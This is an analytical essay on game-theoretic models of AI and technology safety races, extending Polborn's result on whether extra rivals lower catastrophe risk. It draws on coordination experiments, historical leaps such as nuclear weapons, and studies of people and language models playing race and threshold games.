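Polborn's finding that extra rivals lower the risk requires a prize ratio of 1 or less. It also assumes that the most tempting step is a small one, that newcomers are no more reckless than the existing players, and that a single threshold applies to everybody's technology. If any of these three assumptions fails, another rival can make the race more dangerous. Polborn does not consider these cases, but his payoffs are enough to work them out.

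### A choice between two levels

Suppose the players can choose only between a safe level, which carries no risk, and a bold level, which makes a technology K times as strong but brings a chance p of catastrophe. Decisiveness is 1. If all N players stay safe, each wins with probability 1/N. A player who switches to the bold level alone has a strength of K against N−1 rivals with a strength of 1 each, and so wins with probability K/(N−1+K). The gain is

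K/(N−1+K) − 1/N = (N−1)(K−1) / (N(N−1+K))

If the bold level is one and a half times as strong, switching adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning when there are two players and 4.3 points when there are ten. This pattern underlies Polborn's result. If the bold level is overwhelmingly strong, a player who switches alone is almost certain to win, however many rivals there are. The gain is then about 50 points with two players and 90 with ten, because a player in a crowded race starts with a much smaller chance.

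Comparing the formulas for N and N+1 players shows that adding a rival to a race of N lowers the gain only if K is below N(N−1). A third player therefore lowers the gain if the bold level is less than twice as strong as the safe one, and a fourth does so if it is less than six times as strong.

The player also has to consider the danger. Switching alone does not pay if

π/N ≥ (1−p) × π × K/(N−1+K) − p

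Solving for p gives the risk that is just high enough to deter everyone:

p ≥ π(N−1)(K−1) / (N(N−1+(1+π)K))

The table shows this risk for a prize ratio of 0.5. A higher figure means that restraint is harder to maintain.

| Strength of the bold level (K) | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 14.1% | 17.6% | 18.9% | 16.9% |
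| 100 | 16.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% | 28.0% |
| Very large | 16.7% | 22.2% | 26.7% | 30.0% |

Suppose the bold level is 100 times as strong and brings a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Two players can both stay safe, because a risk of 16.4 percent is enough to deter them. With a third player, deterrence takes a risk of 21.7 percent, so the players can't all stay safe and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 20 percent.

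Another rival makes restraint easier only if (1+π)K is below N(N−1). When K is barely above 1, the bold level is only slightly above the safe one, and this condition reduces to the earlier limit on the prize ratio. For larger steps it is much stricter. With a prize ratio of 0.5, a third player makes restraint easier only if the bold level is less than one-third stronger than the safe one. Restraint is hardest with about 1 + √((1+π)K) players. At the same prize ratio, that is about five players when K is 10 and thirteen when K is 100.

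### A counterexample within Polborn's assumptions

The two-level example differs slightly from Polborn's game, in which players can also choose any level in between. But they can face almost the same choice even when the risk curve is smooth.

In this example, decisiveness is 1 and everybody's prize ratio is 0.7. Levels up to 1 are known to be safe. The risk climbs from 0 to 20 percent between 1 and 1.05, then hardly rises up to the maximum level of 10. The players might believe, for instance, that the technology either becomes deadly as soon as anyone goes a little too far or is harmless at any level. The curve can be smooth, and even the maximum level leaves an 80 percent chance of survival, so it meets all of Polborn's assumptions.

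Because the risk climbs gradually at first, the players go very slightly past 1. If the curve is steepest halfway up the climb, they stop at about 1.0004, where the risk is roughly 0.003 percent. Another small step would add too much risk to be worth taking, though a player might still prefer to go all the way to 10.

| Players | Payoff from staying near 1 | Payoff from going to 10 alone |
|---|---|---|
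| 2 | 0.7/2 = 0.350 | 0.8 × 10/11 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.7/3 = 0.233 | 0.8 × 10/12 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.267 |

Adding a third player means the players can no longer stay near 1, as two can, or settle anywhere else below the maximum of 10. Where the risk is climbing, each player would still gain by going to 10, and where it is nearly flat, every small step adds strength at almost no extra risk. They all end up at 10, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and an expected payoff of about −0.01 each. The same happens with any number of players up to about a dozen. With fourteen or more, staying near 1 is possible again, because even a player ten times as strong as each rival would win less than half the time.

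The marginal condition implies that the three players should be slightly safer than the two. Polborn's proof assumes that when the best equilibrium is below the maximum, it lies exactly where, by that condition, a player stops gaining from a small step. But the condition is only necessary, as his own proposition states. In an equilibrium, players must also have nothing to gain from larger jumps, and here they do gain from one. His result about the number of rivals is therefore false in general, even for prize ratios below 1.

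The marginal condition is enough if two more assumptions hold. The first is that decisiveness is at most 1, so that each further step adds less to the chance of winning than the step before. The second is that the hazard rate never falls as x rises. The hazard rate is the chance that a small further rise is fatal, given that the current level was not. Under these assumptions, a player who would not gain from a small step would not gain from a large one either. The earlier straight-line examples with a decisiveness of 1 meet both requirements, and Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption about the hazard rate in their own model. In the counterexample, the hazard rate is high during the climb and then drops to almost nothing, which makes the jump attractive.

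### Corrected figures for decisive contests

In a very decisive contest, large jumps can matter even if the danger rises steadily. Polborn plots the chance of catastrophe against the number of players in two charts, one with a decisiveness of 3 and the other with 30. Both use a prize ratio of 0.1 and a straight-line risk curve. He drew them from the marginal condition, so they leave out large jumps.

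To include them, suppose all the players are at a level where the risk is r, and one goes to t times that level. Its chance of winning becomes P = t^α / (N−1+t^α), and the risk becomes tr. The move does not pay if

(1−r)π/N − r ≥ (1−tr)πP − tr

which rearranges to

r ≥ π(P − 1/N) / (t − 1 + π(tP − 1/N))

This must hold for every t above 1, so the risk in the best equilibrium is the highest value the right side reaches or approaches over that range. The table compares this risk with the figure from Polborn's formula.

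| Players | Decisiveness 3, Polborn's formula | Decisiveness 3, all jumps | Decisiveness 30, Polborn's formula | Decisiveness 30, all jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 35.4% | 39.1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

The risk still falls as players join, but much more slowly in the decisive contest. Going from two players to ten lowers it by only about a sixth, whereas the chart shows it falling by half.

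By Polborn's formula, ten players in a race with a decisiveness of 30 could all stop at a risk of 21.1 percent. But one of them could then go 14.5 percent higher, to a risk of 24.2 percent, and raise its chance of winning from 10 to 87 percent. Its chance of both surviving and winning would rise by about 58 percentage points. Even at a prize ratio of 0.1, that gain is worth 5.8 points of added risk, and the move adds only about 3. Such a jump stops being worthwhile only once the players are at 34.4 percent.

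A jump works so well because each extra percent of lead adds more to the chance of winning than the one before, until the player has roughly an even chance. With ten players, the first percent of lead adds 3 percentage points, while going from 7 to 8 percent adds 7 points. Two players already start with an even chance, so their figures need no correction.

Economists made a similar mistake with ordinary contests. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) discusses a 1989 experiment in which two people competed for a prize of 8 dollars with a decisiveness of 3. Setting the value of a little more effort equal to its cost gives a prediction of 6 dollars each, or 12 dollars spent on a prize worth 8. The participants spent 3.34 dollars on average. Baye and colleagues point out that the prediction was not an equilibrium, because the calculation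 left out the option of quitting.

In those contests, as in Polborn's game, checking only small changes becomes less reliable as the number of contestants grows. Schweinzer and Segev (2008), in *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests*, prove that if cost is proportional to effort and the winner takes everything, n identical contestants can all settle on the same fixed effort only when decisiveness is at most n/(n−1). The limit is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten. The tempting large change in these contests is to give up, rather than to leap ahead as in Polborn's game.

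### Leaps in real technologies

Technologies sometimes improve abruptly. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) searched 37 technological trends for single events that brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace. She found ten clear cases, including nuclear weapons. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful.

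In 1942, physicists feared that any nuclear explosion might ignite the air, so a government deciding whether to build the bomb faced something close to the two-level choice, with K over 2,000. With a prize ratio of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 1, two governments would both have held back only if they thought the chance of ignition was above 16.7 percent. For ten governments to hold back, they would have had to put the chance at almost 30 percent. Even Fermi's joking estimate was only ten percent. On these assumptions, two rivals were already enough to lead governments to build the bomb, and adding more would not have changed that.

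A leap in a technical measure is not always a leap in strength, though. Grace's other cases include the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells about 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile. But its payload was small, and it could hit only city-sized targets. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, ran at a loss for years. Grace was also looking for discontinuities, so they may be less common in technology generally than ten cases in 37 trends suggest.

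AI companies can loosen some restrictions gradually, for example by raising how much money a system may spend without approval. But letting the system act with no human approval at all is a single large change, and could make it many times faster. Polborn's result is more reliable for the first kind of restriction than for the second. Even with the second kind, a leap is especially tempting only if it adds far more strength than danger. Nobody knows the risk curve for AI well enough to say whether it has a flat stretch like the one in the counterexample.

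### Reckless newcomers

Polborn compares races of different sizes while keeping the highest prize ratio the same, but in a real race, a newcomer might be keener to win than anyone already in it. The newcomer's ratio needs to be only slightly higher to raise the risk. In the usual example, where two players have ratios of 0.5, a third raises the risk if its ratio is above about 0.53.

Suppose each player's prize ratio is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With N players, the highest ratio is N/(N+1) on average. Putting this average into the marginal condition gives the third column of the table. The last column shows what would happen if the highest ratio stayed at two thirds.

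| Players | Average highest prize ratio | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the highest ratio stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 7.0% | 5.3% |

The risk is now slightly higher with three players than with any other number. Using the average highest ratio is a shortcut, but averaging the risk itself over all possible draws gives nearly the same answer: 10.8 percent for two players, 11.6 percent for three and 11.0 percent for four.

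Newcomers matter more if reckless developers are rare. Suppose one in ten potential developers is reckless, with a prize ratio of 0.9, and the rest have a ratio of 0.1. A race between two will probably include no reckless player, and the average risk is 4.4 percent. With five players, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one is reckless, and the average risk peaks at 5.4 percent. Beyond five, the smaller value of a lead outweighs the growing chance of a reckless player, and the average risk falls to 4.8 percent with ten players, which is still higher than with two.

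The outlook is worse if recklessness has no upper limit. The same is true of optimism, because the unilateralist's curse gets worse as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a newcomer with quite different aims from those already involved. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

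AI developers seem to differ a lot in caution. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. Out of a possible 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The three youngest companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023, failed. This fits the worry about newcomers, but the grades cover matters such as transparency and governance. A company could fail because it thinks the danger is small or because it has spent little on safety, not because it is desperate to win.

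The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger limits. Some made pausing depend on what competitors do. Polborn's cautious players behave similarly, since they see no point in holding back alone. But in his game the cautious players would catch up completely, and the wide spread of grades suggests that real companies have not.

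### A separate threshold for each technology

If each technology has its own threshold, every newcomer brings another chance of disaster.

Suppose the thresholds are independent, and a catastrophe caused by any one technology still kills everybody. If each player runs a risk of r, the chance that all the technologies are safe is (1−r)^N. A player who raises its level by one percent lowers the chance that its own technology is safe by ε percent. The overall chance of survival is the product of the players' individual chances, so it also falls by ε percent. The gain from a small lead and the loss from a catastrophe are the same as before. Each player therefore stops at the same level as in the best equilibrium with a shared threshold, but the total risk is now 1 − (1−r)^N.

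The next table uses a prize ratio of 0.5, a decisiveness of 1 and a linear risk for each technology. In the last column, half the effect of each small step comes from a shared threshold and half from a separate one.

| Players | One shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Half shared, half separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 17.4% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 23.9% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 29.6% | 19.0% |
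| 10 | 4.1% | 34.3% | 20.6% |

With separate thresholds, each player is more careful in a larger race, but not by enough to make up for the extra technologies. As the number of players grows, the total risk approaches 39 percent.

A small amount of independent danger is enough to reverse Polborn's result. In this example, adding a third player lowers the risk only if at least 95 percent of the danger is shared. Ten players are safer than two only if at least 81 percent is shared.

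Separate thresholds do have the advantage that a player who holds back makes everyone safer, even if a rival goes further. Maximal recklessness is therefore no longer an equilibrium in this example, because each player would gain by cutting back. A cautious player also no longer has to match a reckless one. If one of two players has a prize ratio of 0.5 and the other has 0.1, the first runs a risk of 5.8 percent with its own technology and the second runs 1.7 percent. The combined risk is 7.4 percent, compared with 9.1 percent if they shared a threshold and the second player followed the first. If both survive, the reckless player wins 78 percent of the time.

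Few real technologies are likely to meet the 95 percent requirement, though the danger of igniting the atmosphere probably did. AI companies use similar methods, so if one of those methods produces systems that people cannot control, it may do so at every company. But a company can also make its own mistake in testing a system or guarding access to it, and a rival's good luck doesn't prevent that. So a third AI developer probably adds to the total risk even if it makes the other two slightly more careful.

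Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are more closely correlated. Making the technologies more alike would therefore not necessarily reduce the risk.

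## Which of the many equilibria is played

The finding that extra rivals lower the risk applies only if the players reach the best of their many equilibria, and we can't tell from the marginal condition whether they will. If larger groups are more likely to end up in a bad equilibrium, a tenth rival could make a race more dangerous even though it makes a safer outcome possible.

### Why players might find the best equilibrium

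Polborn cites Hirshleifer's argument that the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game is a natural one for the players to coordinate on. In Polborn's game, nobody has a reason to prefer another equilibrium, because all the players, including the most reckless, want the common level to be as low as possible. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, writes that the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of equilibrium selection gives priority to the same principle. If one equilibrium is better for everybody than all the others, the theory predicts that the players will play it.

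However, the best equilibrium of a safety race is hard to locate. In the usual example with two players it lies at 9.1, calculated from the risk curve, the decisiveness of the contest and the highest prize ratio. Real rivals know none of these exactly. Suppose three players all aim for the best equilibrium but estimate it at 8, 9 and 12. The player who estimates 12 sets the risk for everyone, so honest mistakes tend to push the risk up. The two levels that are easy to find are complete safety and maximal recklessness, and only maximal recklessness can last.

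### Moving one after another

Polborn also says in a footnote that if the players chose one after another, only the best equilibrium would remain. He gives no proof, but the reasoning is simple for two identical players.

Suppose both players have a prize ratio of 0.5, decisiveness is 1, and the second player sees the first's choice before making its own. If the first chooses 40, the second matches it and each has an expected payoff of −0.25. If the first chooses 9.1, the second again does best to match it, and each gets 0.136. The first player therefore has no reason to choose 40. It will not go below 9.1 either, because if it chose 8, for example, the second would choose about 9 and the first player's payoff would fall to 0.125. The second player could threaten to drop all its restrictions whatever the first does, but carrying out the threat would hurt the second player too, so the first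 can ignore it.

With other players, Polborn's remark is wrong, but the correct result is more encouraging than his. The table gives four cases with two players and linear risk, calculated from Polborn's payoffs.

| First player's prize ratio | Second player's prize ratio | Decisiveness | Risk in the best equilibrium | Risk if they move in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
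| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 50% | almost 0% |

In the second case, the reckless player moves first. It wants to go beyond 2.3 only to get ahead, but the cautious player will match any level of 2.3 or higher. Going further would add danger without giving the reckless player a lead, so it stops at 2.3, where the cautious player would also stop.

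In the third case, the cautious player moves first and gives up by keeping every restriction. The second player can then win with even the weakest technology, so it has no reason to run any risk. The cautious player survives but loses the race, for a payoff of 0, which is better than the −0.05 it would get at a risk of 9.1 percent. Giving up is also the best choice in the fourth case, because decisiveness is so high that even a player with a ratio of 0.5 loses more from the danger than it can expect to gain from the prize.

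These results require the first player's choice to be visible and final. If the reckless player in the second case could act again after its rival had settled at 2.3, it would go further and the rival would follow. The player who gave up would also be tempted to return once its rival had settled for a weak technology. A company can announce a restriction publicly, but it can rarely prove that the restriction is permanent. In a race with more players, all but one would have to give up before the last could win safely.

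### How much trust restraint requires

When the players choose simultaneously, each has to guess whether the others will hold back. Suppose a player will hold back only if it sees at least a 50 percent chance that all its rivals will too. A player with one rival then needs to be at least 50 percent confident that the rival will hold back, while a player with nine rivals who decide independently needs to be about 93 percent confident in each, because 0.93⁹ is roughly 0.5.

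Whether a player should require even odds depends on what it fears. Suppose the choice is between the best equilibrium and maximal recklessness. In the usual two-player example, a player should hold back even if it sees only a 5 percent chance that its rival will. If it drops all restrictions while the rival holds back, it needlessly raises the risk from 9.1 to 80 percent. If it holds back while the rival does not, the danger is there anyway, and it loses only most of its share in a prize it would probably not live to collect. With nine rivals, it would need to trust each at about 68 percent, which is much higher than 5 percent but still below the 93 percent needed for even odds that all nine hold back.

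A small step is much harder to resist. A player who goes slightly further always gains a small lead over rivals who stay put, or keeps up with those who do not. But it adds danger only if none of its rivals has gone as far. If each rival holds back with probability q, the chance that they all do is q^(N−1), and the marginal condition becomes

α(N−1)π_N / (N(N+π_N)) ≤ q^(N−1) × ε(x)

With complete trust, q is 1 and this is the original condition. Any doubt makes the right side smaller, so the players stop only at a higher level, where the danger grows faster. The table shows the risk at the lowest level that can withstand a given amount of doubt, for a prize ratio of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 1. Polborn does not consider such doubts.

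| Trust in each rival | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 15.1% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 80% (the maximum) |

At 90 percent trust, the number of players makes almost no difference to the risk. Extra rivals lower the risk when trust is higher than that, as Polborn says, and raise it when trust is lower. The exact dividing line assumes that rivals decide independently. If their choices to hold back or go further tend to coincide, a larger group needs less trust in each member.

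So in this example, suspicion alone is unlikely to make players suddenly rush to maximal recklessness. A gradual rise is more plausible, with each player loosening its restrictions a little because it suspects that another is about to loosen its own.

### Large groups and pairs

The best-known experiment on this kind of trust is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). As Crawford describes it, each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student's pay in each round was 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

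Every common effort from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium, and 7 is the best for everybody. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains a player 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. To choose 7, a player therefore needs even odds that all the others will too. In a group of this size, that means each of the others must be about 95 percent likely to choose 7.

The students did not manage it. Their first choices varied widely. After each round they learned only the lowest effort in the group, and within ten rounds 72 percent of them had dropped to 1. The researchers then made effort free, which left no reason to choose anything but 7. 84 percent of the students chose 7 at once, and 96 percent did so by the fifth round. When the researchers brought back the cost, 84 percent were at 1 within five rounds, even though the students evidently understood the game and almost all of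 them had just been choosing 7.

Some of the same students then played in pairs under the original rules. Of those who kept the same partner, 90 percent reached 7 within seven rounds, although they had failed twice in the large group. Efforts showed no clear trend when students got a new partner every round.

Crawford explains the difference with a simpler game in which people choose an effort of 1 or 2. An effort of 1 always earns 1. An effort of 2 earns 2 if everyone in the group chooses it and 0 otherwise. If a large population meets in random pairs, 2 is the better choice on average as long as more than half the population chooses it, so a few cautious people don't change the best choice. If the whole population plays as one group, a single person who chooses 1 makes 1 the better choice for everyone else. People who learn from the previous round will then switch to 1 and stay there.

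The lowest choice has this effect only because it alone determines the outcome. Van Huyck and his co-authors also ran a version for groups of nine in which pay depended on the group's median effort and on how close each person came to it. Those groups settled at their first-round median, whatever it was, and did not fall to the lowest effort. In a safety race, the highest activity level determines the danger, so one outlier matters as much as it does when the lowest choice determines the outcome.

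The experiments support the worry about larger races, but they do not show that real rivals would become as reckless as possible. Each unit of effort cost the same 10 cents at every level, so nothing slowed the fall in effort. In Polborn's straight-line example, each further increase in risk is less attractive than the one before, so small doubts raise the risk by a few points rather than pushing it to the maximum. In the version of the experiment with free effort, which resembles a race where winning is worth almost nothing, people did find the best outcome.

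### Longer play, talking and bargaining

People might do better with more time to build trust. In a 1998 experiment by Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart, one of six groups of eight people reached the best equilibrium when they played for 10 rounds, three of six when they played for 30, and five of six when they played for 90.

In *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023) tested this with 312 people in Copenhagen. They used groups of four, which should have made the task easier, but they also made extra effort less profitable. A player who raised effort by one unit lost twice as much if any partner did not follow as they gained if all three did. Raising effort was therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all three would follow was at least two in three, which meant about 87 percent trust in each. Three of 38 groups reached the best equilibrium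 after 10 rounds, and four of 40 after 50 rounds. Changing the stakes per round made no difference either. People who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning tended to be in more successful groups.

The larger experiment is better evidence because the smaller one had only six groups for each length of play. But the two designs differ in group size and in the reward for effort, so the newer result does not prove that the older one was due to chance.

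The first round of the Copenhagen experiment may matter more for a safety race than the other 49, because players might not get a second round after a real catastrophe. Across the experiment's four versions, people began with an average effort of about 5, but the lowest effort in a group of four averaged only 2.5 to 2.8. This gap appeared before anyone could have learned from earlier rounds to expect low effort from others. If restraint varies as much among developers, the least restrained will be far below the average, and adding developers will tend to widen the gap.

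Talking beforehand usually helps players reach a better outcome in games like these, though most of the experiments that show this used small groups. In one experiment where two groups competed, letting members talk within their own group made the overall outcome worse. People who feel close to one another also do much better, apparently because they expect more effort from each other. Rivals racing for a weapon or a market would have neither advantage.

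Sharing the proceeds differently can help too. In the standard experiment, everyone gets an equal share of what the group produces. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, let people bargain over the shares instead and found that coordination improved. They note that people can use bargaining to discipline those who contribute little, although it also makes the reward for effort less certain. A safety race, by contrast, gives the largest expected share to the least careful player. An agreement that denied the prize to a reckless winner would remove that advantage, but the losers would need some power over the winner to enforce it.

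### An AI race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment that recruited people online and matched them in pairs to play an AI race. The 340 people who completed it each played a company that chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

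The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and if the companies tied, they split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. The loser faced no setback and kept its small earnings from the rounds.

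In this race, a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Suppose it lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. If both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 units. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other does not react, the one who chose Unsafe wins with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Its expected earnings rise to about 99 units, while the other player gets 8.6.

It is therefore not surprising that people often chose Unsafe. From the second round on, they did so 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its participants came from a different mix of countries,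 with 69 percent from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others. Once the researchers accounted for participants' background and the course of the race, the three versions no longer differed significantly.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If a player had been Safe in the last round and the race was roughly level, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80 percent. This makes sense, because a player who stays Safe will probably lose the prize.

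The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those in the lead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance and describe them as exploratory.

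Before the race, each participant chose among six gambles, from a certain payment to a large but risky one, but these choices did not predict who would play Unsafe. In Polborn's game, the player most willing to accept danger for the prize determines which levels can last. The experiment suggests that it could be difficult to identify this player beforehand. It does not refute Polborn's result, because how people gamble over a few pounds may have little to do with how much they want to win a race.

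In the experiment, people followed a rival into danger even when following added to their own risk. The temptation to follow should be stronger in Polborn's game, where catching up adds no danger. But the experiment cannot show which equilibrium people would choose in a race with a shared catastrophe, because a reckless player endangered only its own earnings. It also had no hidden threshold, and each race had only two players, so it cannot show how larger groups would behave.

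### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race and extended it to groups of up to five. This could in principle show whether players become more careful as rivals join. The larger races used two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
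|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% Unsafe | 26.8% Unsafe | 21.9% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% Unsafe | 87.0% Unsafe | 84.0% Unsafe |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as players were added. The comparison is a poor test of Polborn's result. The danger was again private, and Pham and colleagues point out that adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions, so they cannot isolate the effect of group size.

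The two models differ far more than groups of different sizes do. In two-player races, the share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for one of Google's Gemini models, with people at 56 percent. Instructions mattered just as much. Telling models to act as a company with a very high rather than a very low appetite for risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies ever let AI agents make such decisions, the most reckless player might be the one instructed to take the most risk.

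It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly answered only 17 percent of the questions about expected payoffs. Larger models would probably do better, but these results are weak evidence about how a player who understood the game would behave.

### Language models that must meet a target

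*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) is more useful on coordination because its players share the danger. Groups of six models played a game originally designed to study climate change. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, there is a known probability that all players lose their remaining units.

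Like Polborn's game, this one has good and bad equilibria. If the probability of loss is above a half, the group does best when it contributes exactly 120, for example 20 from each player. But contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can reach the target alone.

Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested gave about 20 units each whenever there was any risk. This seems to support Hirshleifer's idea of a natural meeting point, since the models arrived at the same number without being able to talk. Groups made up only of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when the probability of loss was 90 percent, and never when it was 10 percent.

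But the level of risk had little effect on how much the models contributed. They gave nearly the same amount at a 10 percent risk, where contributing nothing is better for the whole group, as at 90 percent, and four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero. An equal split is easy to work out from a target of 120, and the models seem to have used it as a default. Players in a safety race with a hidden threshold can't work out an equal split this way because they don't know the target.

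The default also failed when different models played together. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When one copy of it joined five copies of Gemini, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although groups of only Gemini had always reached it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 gave more than their share, so groups of either could cover the missing contribution. In Polborn's game, however, extra restraint by nine cannot make up for a tenth player who goes too far.

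## Race models in which more developers mean more danger

In Polborn's game, any player who passes the hidden threshold destroys everyone, whether or not that player would have won. Several other race models assume that only the winner's technology can cause the catastrophe. That difference is enough to reverse the finding that extra rivals lower the risk.

### Only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first true AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk,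 because the race ends when one team builds the first AI.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. In Polborn's terms, the prize ratio is e/(1−e), so an enmity of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives two reasons why firms might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Being first may bring only a modest advantage, and a disaster might damage the wider economy they depend on.

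The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since researchers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and each such gain is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team would have won anyway, so it costs d/n. The gain equals the cost when

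s = μ / (en)

as long as this is below 1. Otherwise every team chooses full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, which rises with every added team. The gain from cutting safety stays the same because capabilities are uniformly distributed, as in the contests with uniform luck that Ryvkin and Drugov studied. The cost shrinks because each team is less likely to be the one whose safety matters.

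If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20 percent chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the second team, so it does not try to overtake. Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the best two, which forces the leader to be less safe.

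Extra teams can lower the risk only when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams then take the most risks, and in a larger field the winner is less likely to be weak. The table shows the chance of disaster for an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas. Giving up all safety offsets the largest possible gap in capability when μ is 1, but only a quarter of that gap when μ is 4.

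| Teams | Nobody knows any capability, μ = 1 | Everyone knows all capabilities, μ = 1 | Each knows only its own, μ = 1 | Each knows only its own, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 56% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 63% | 3.1% |
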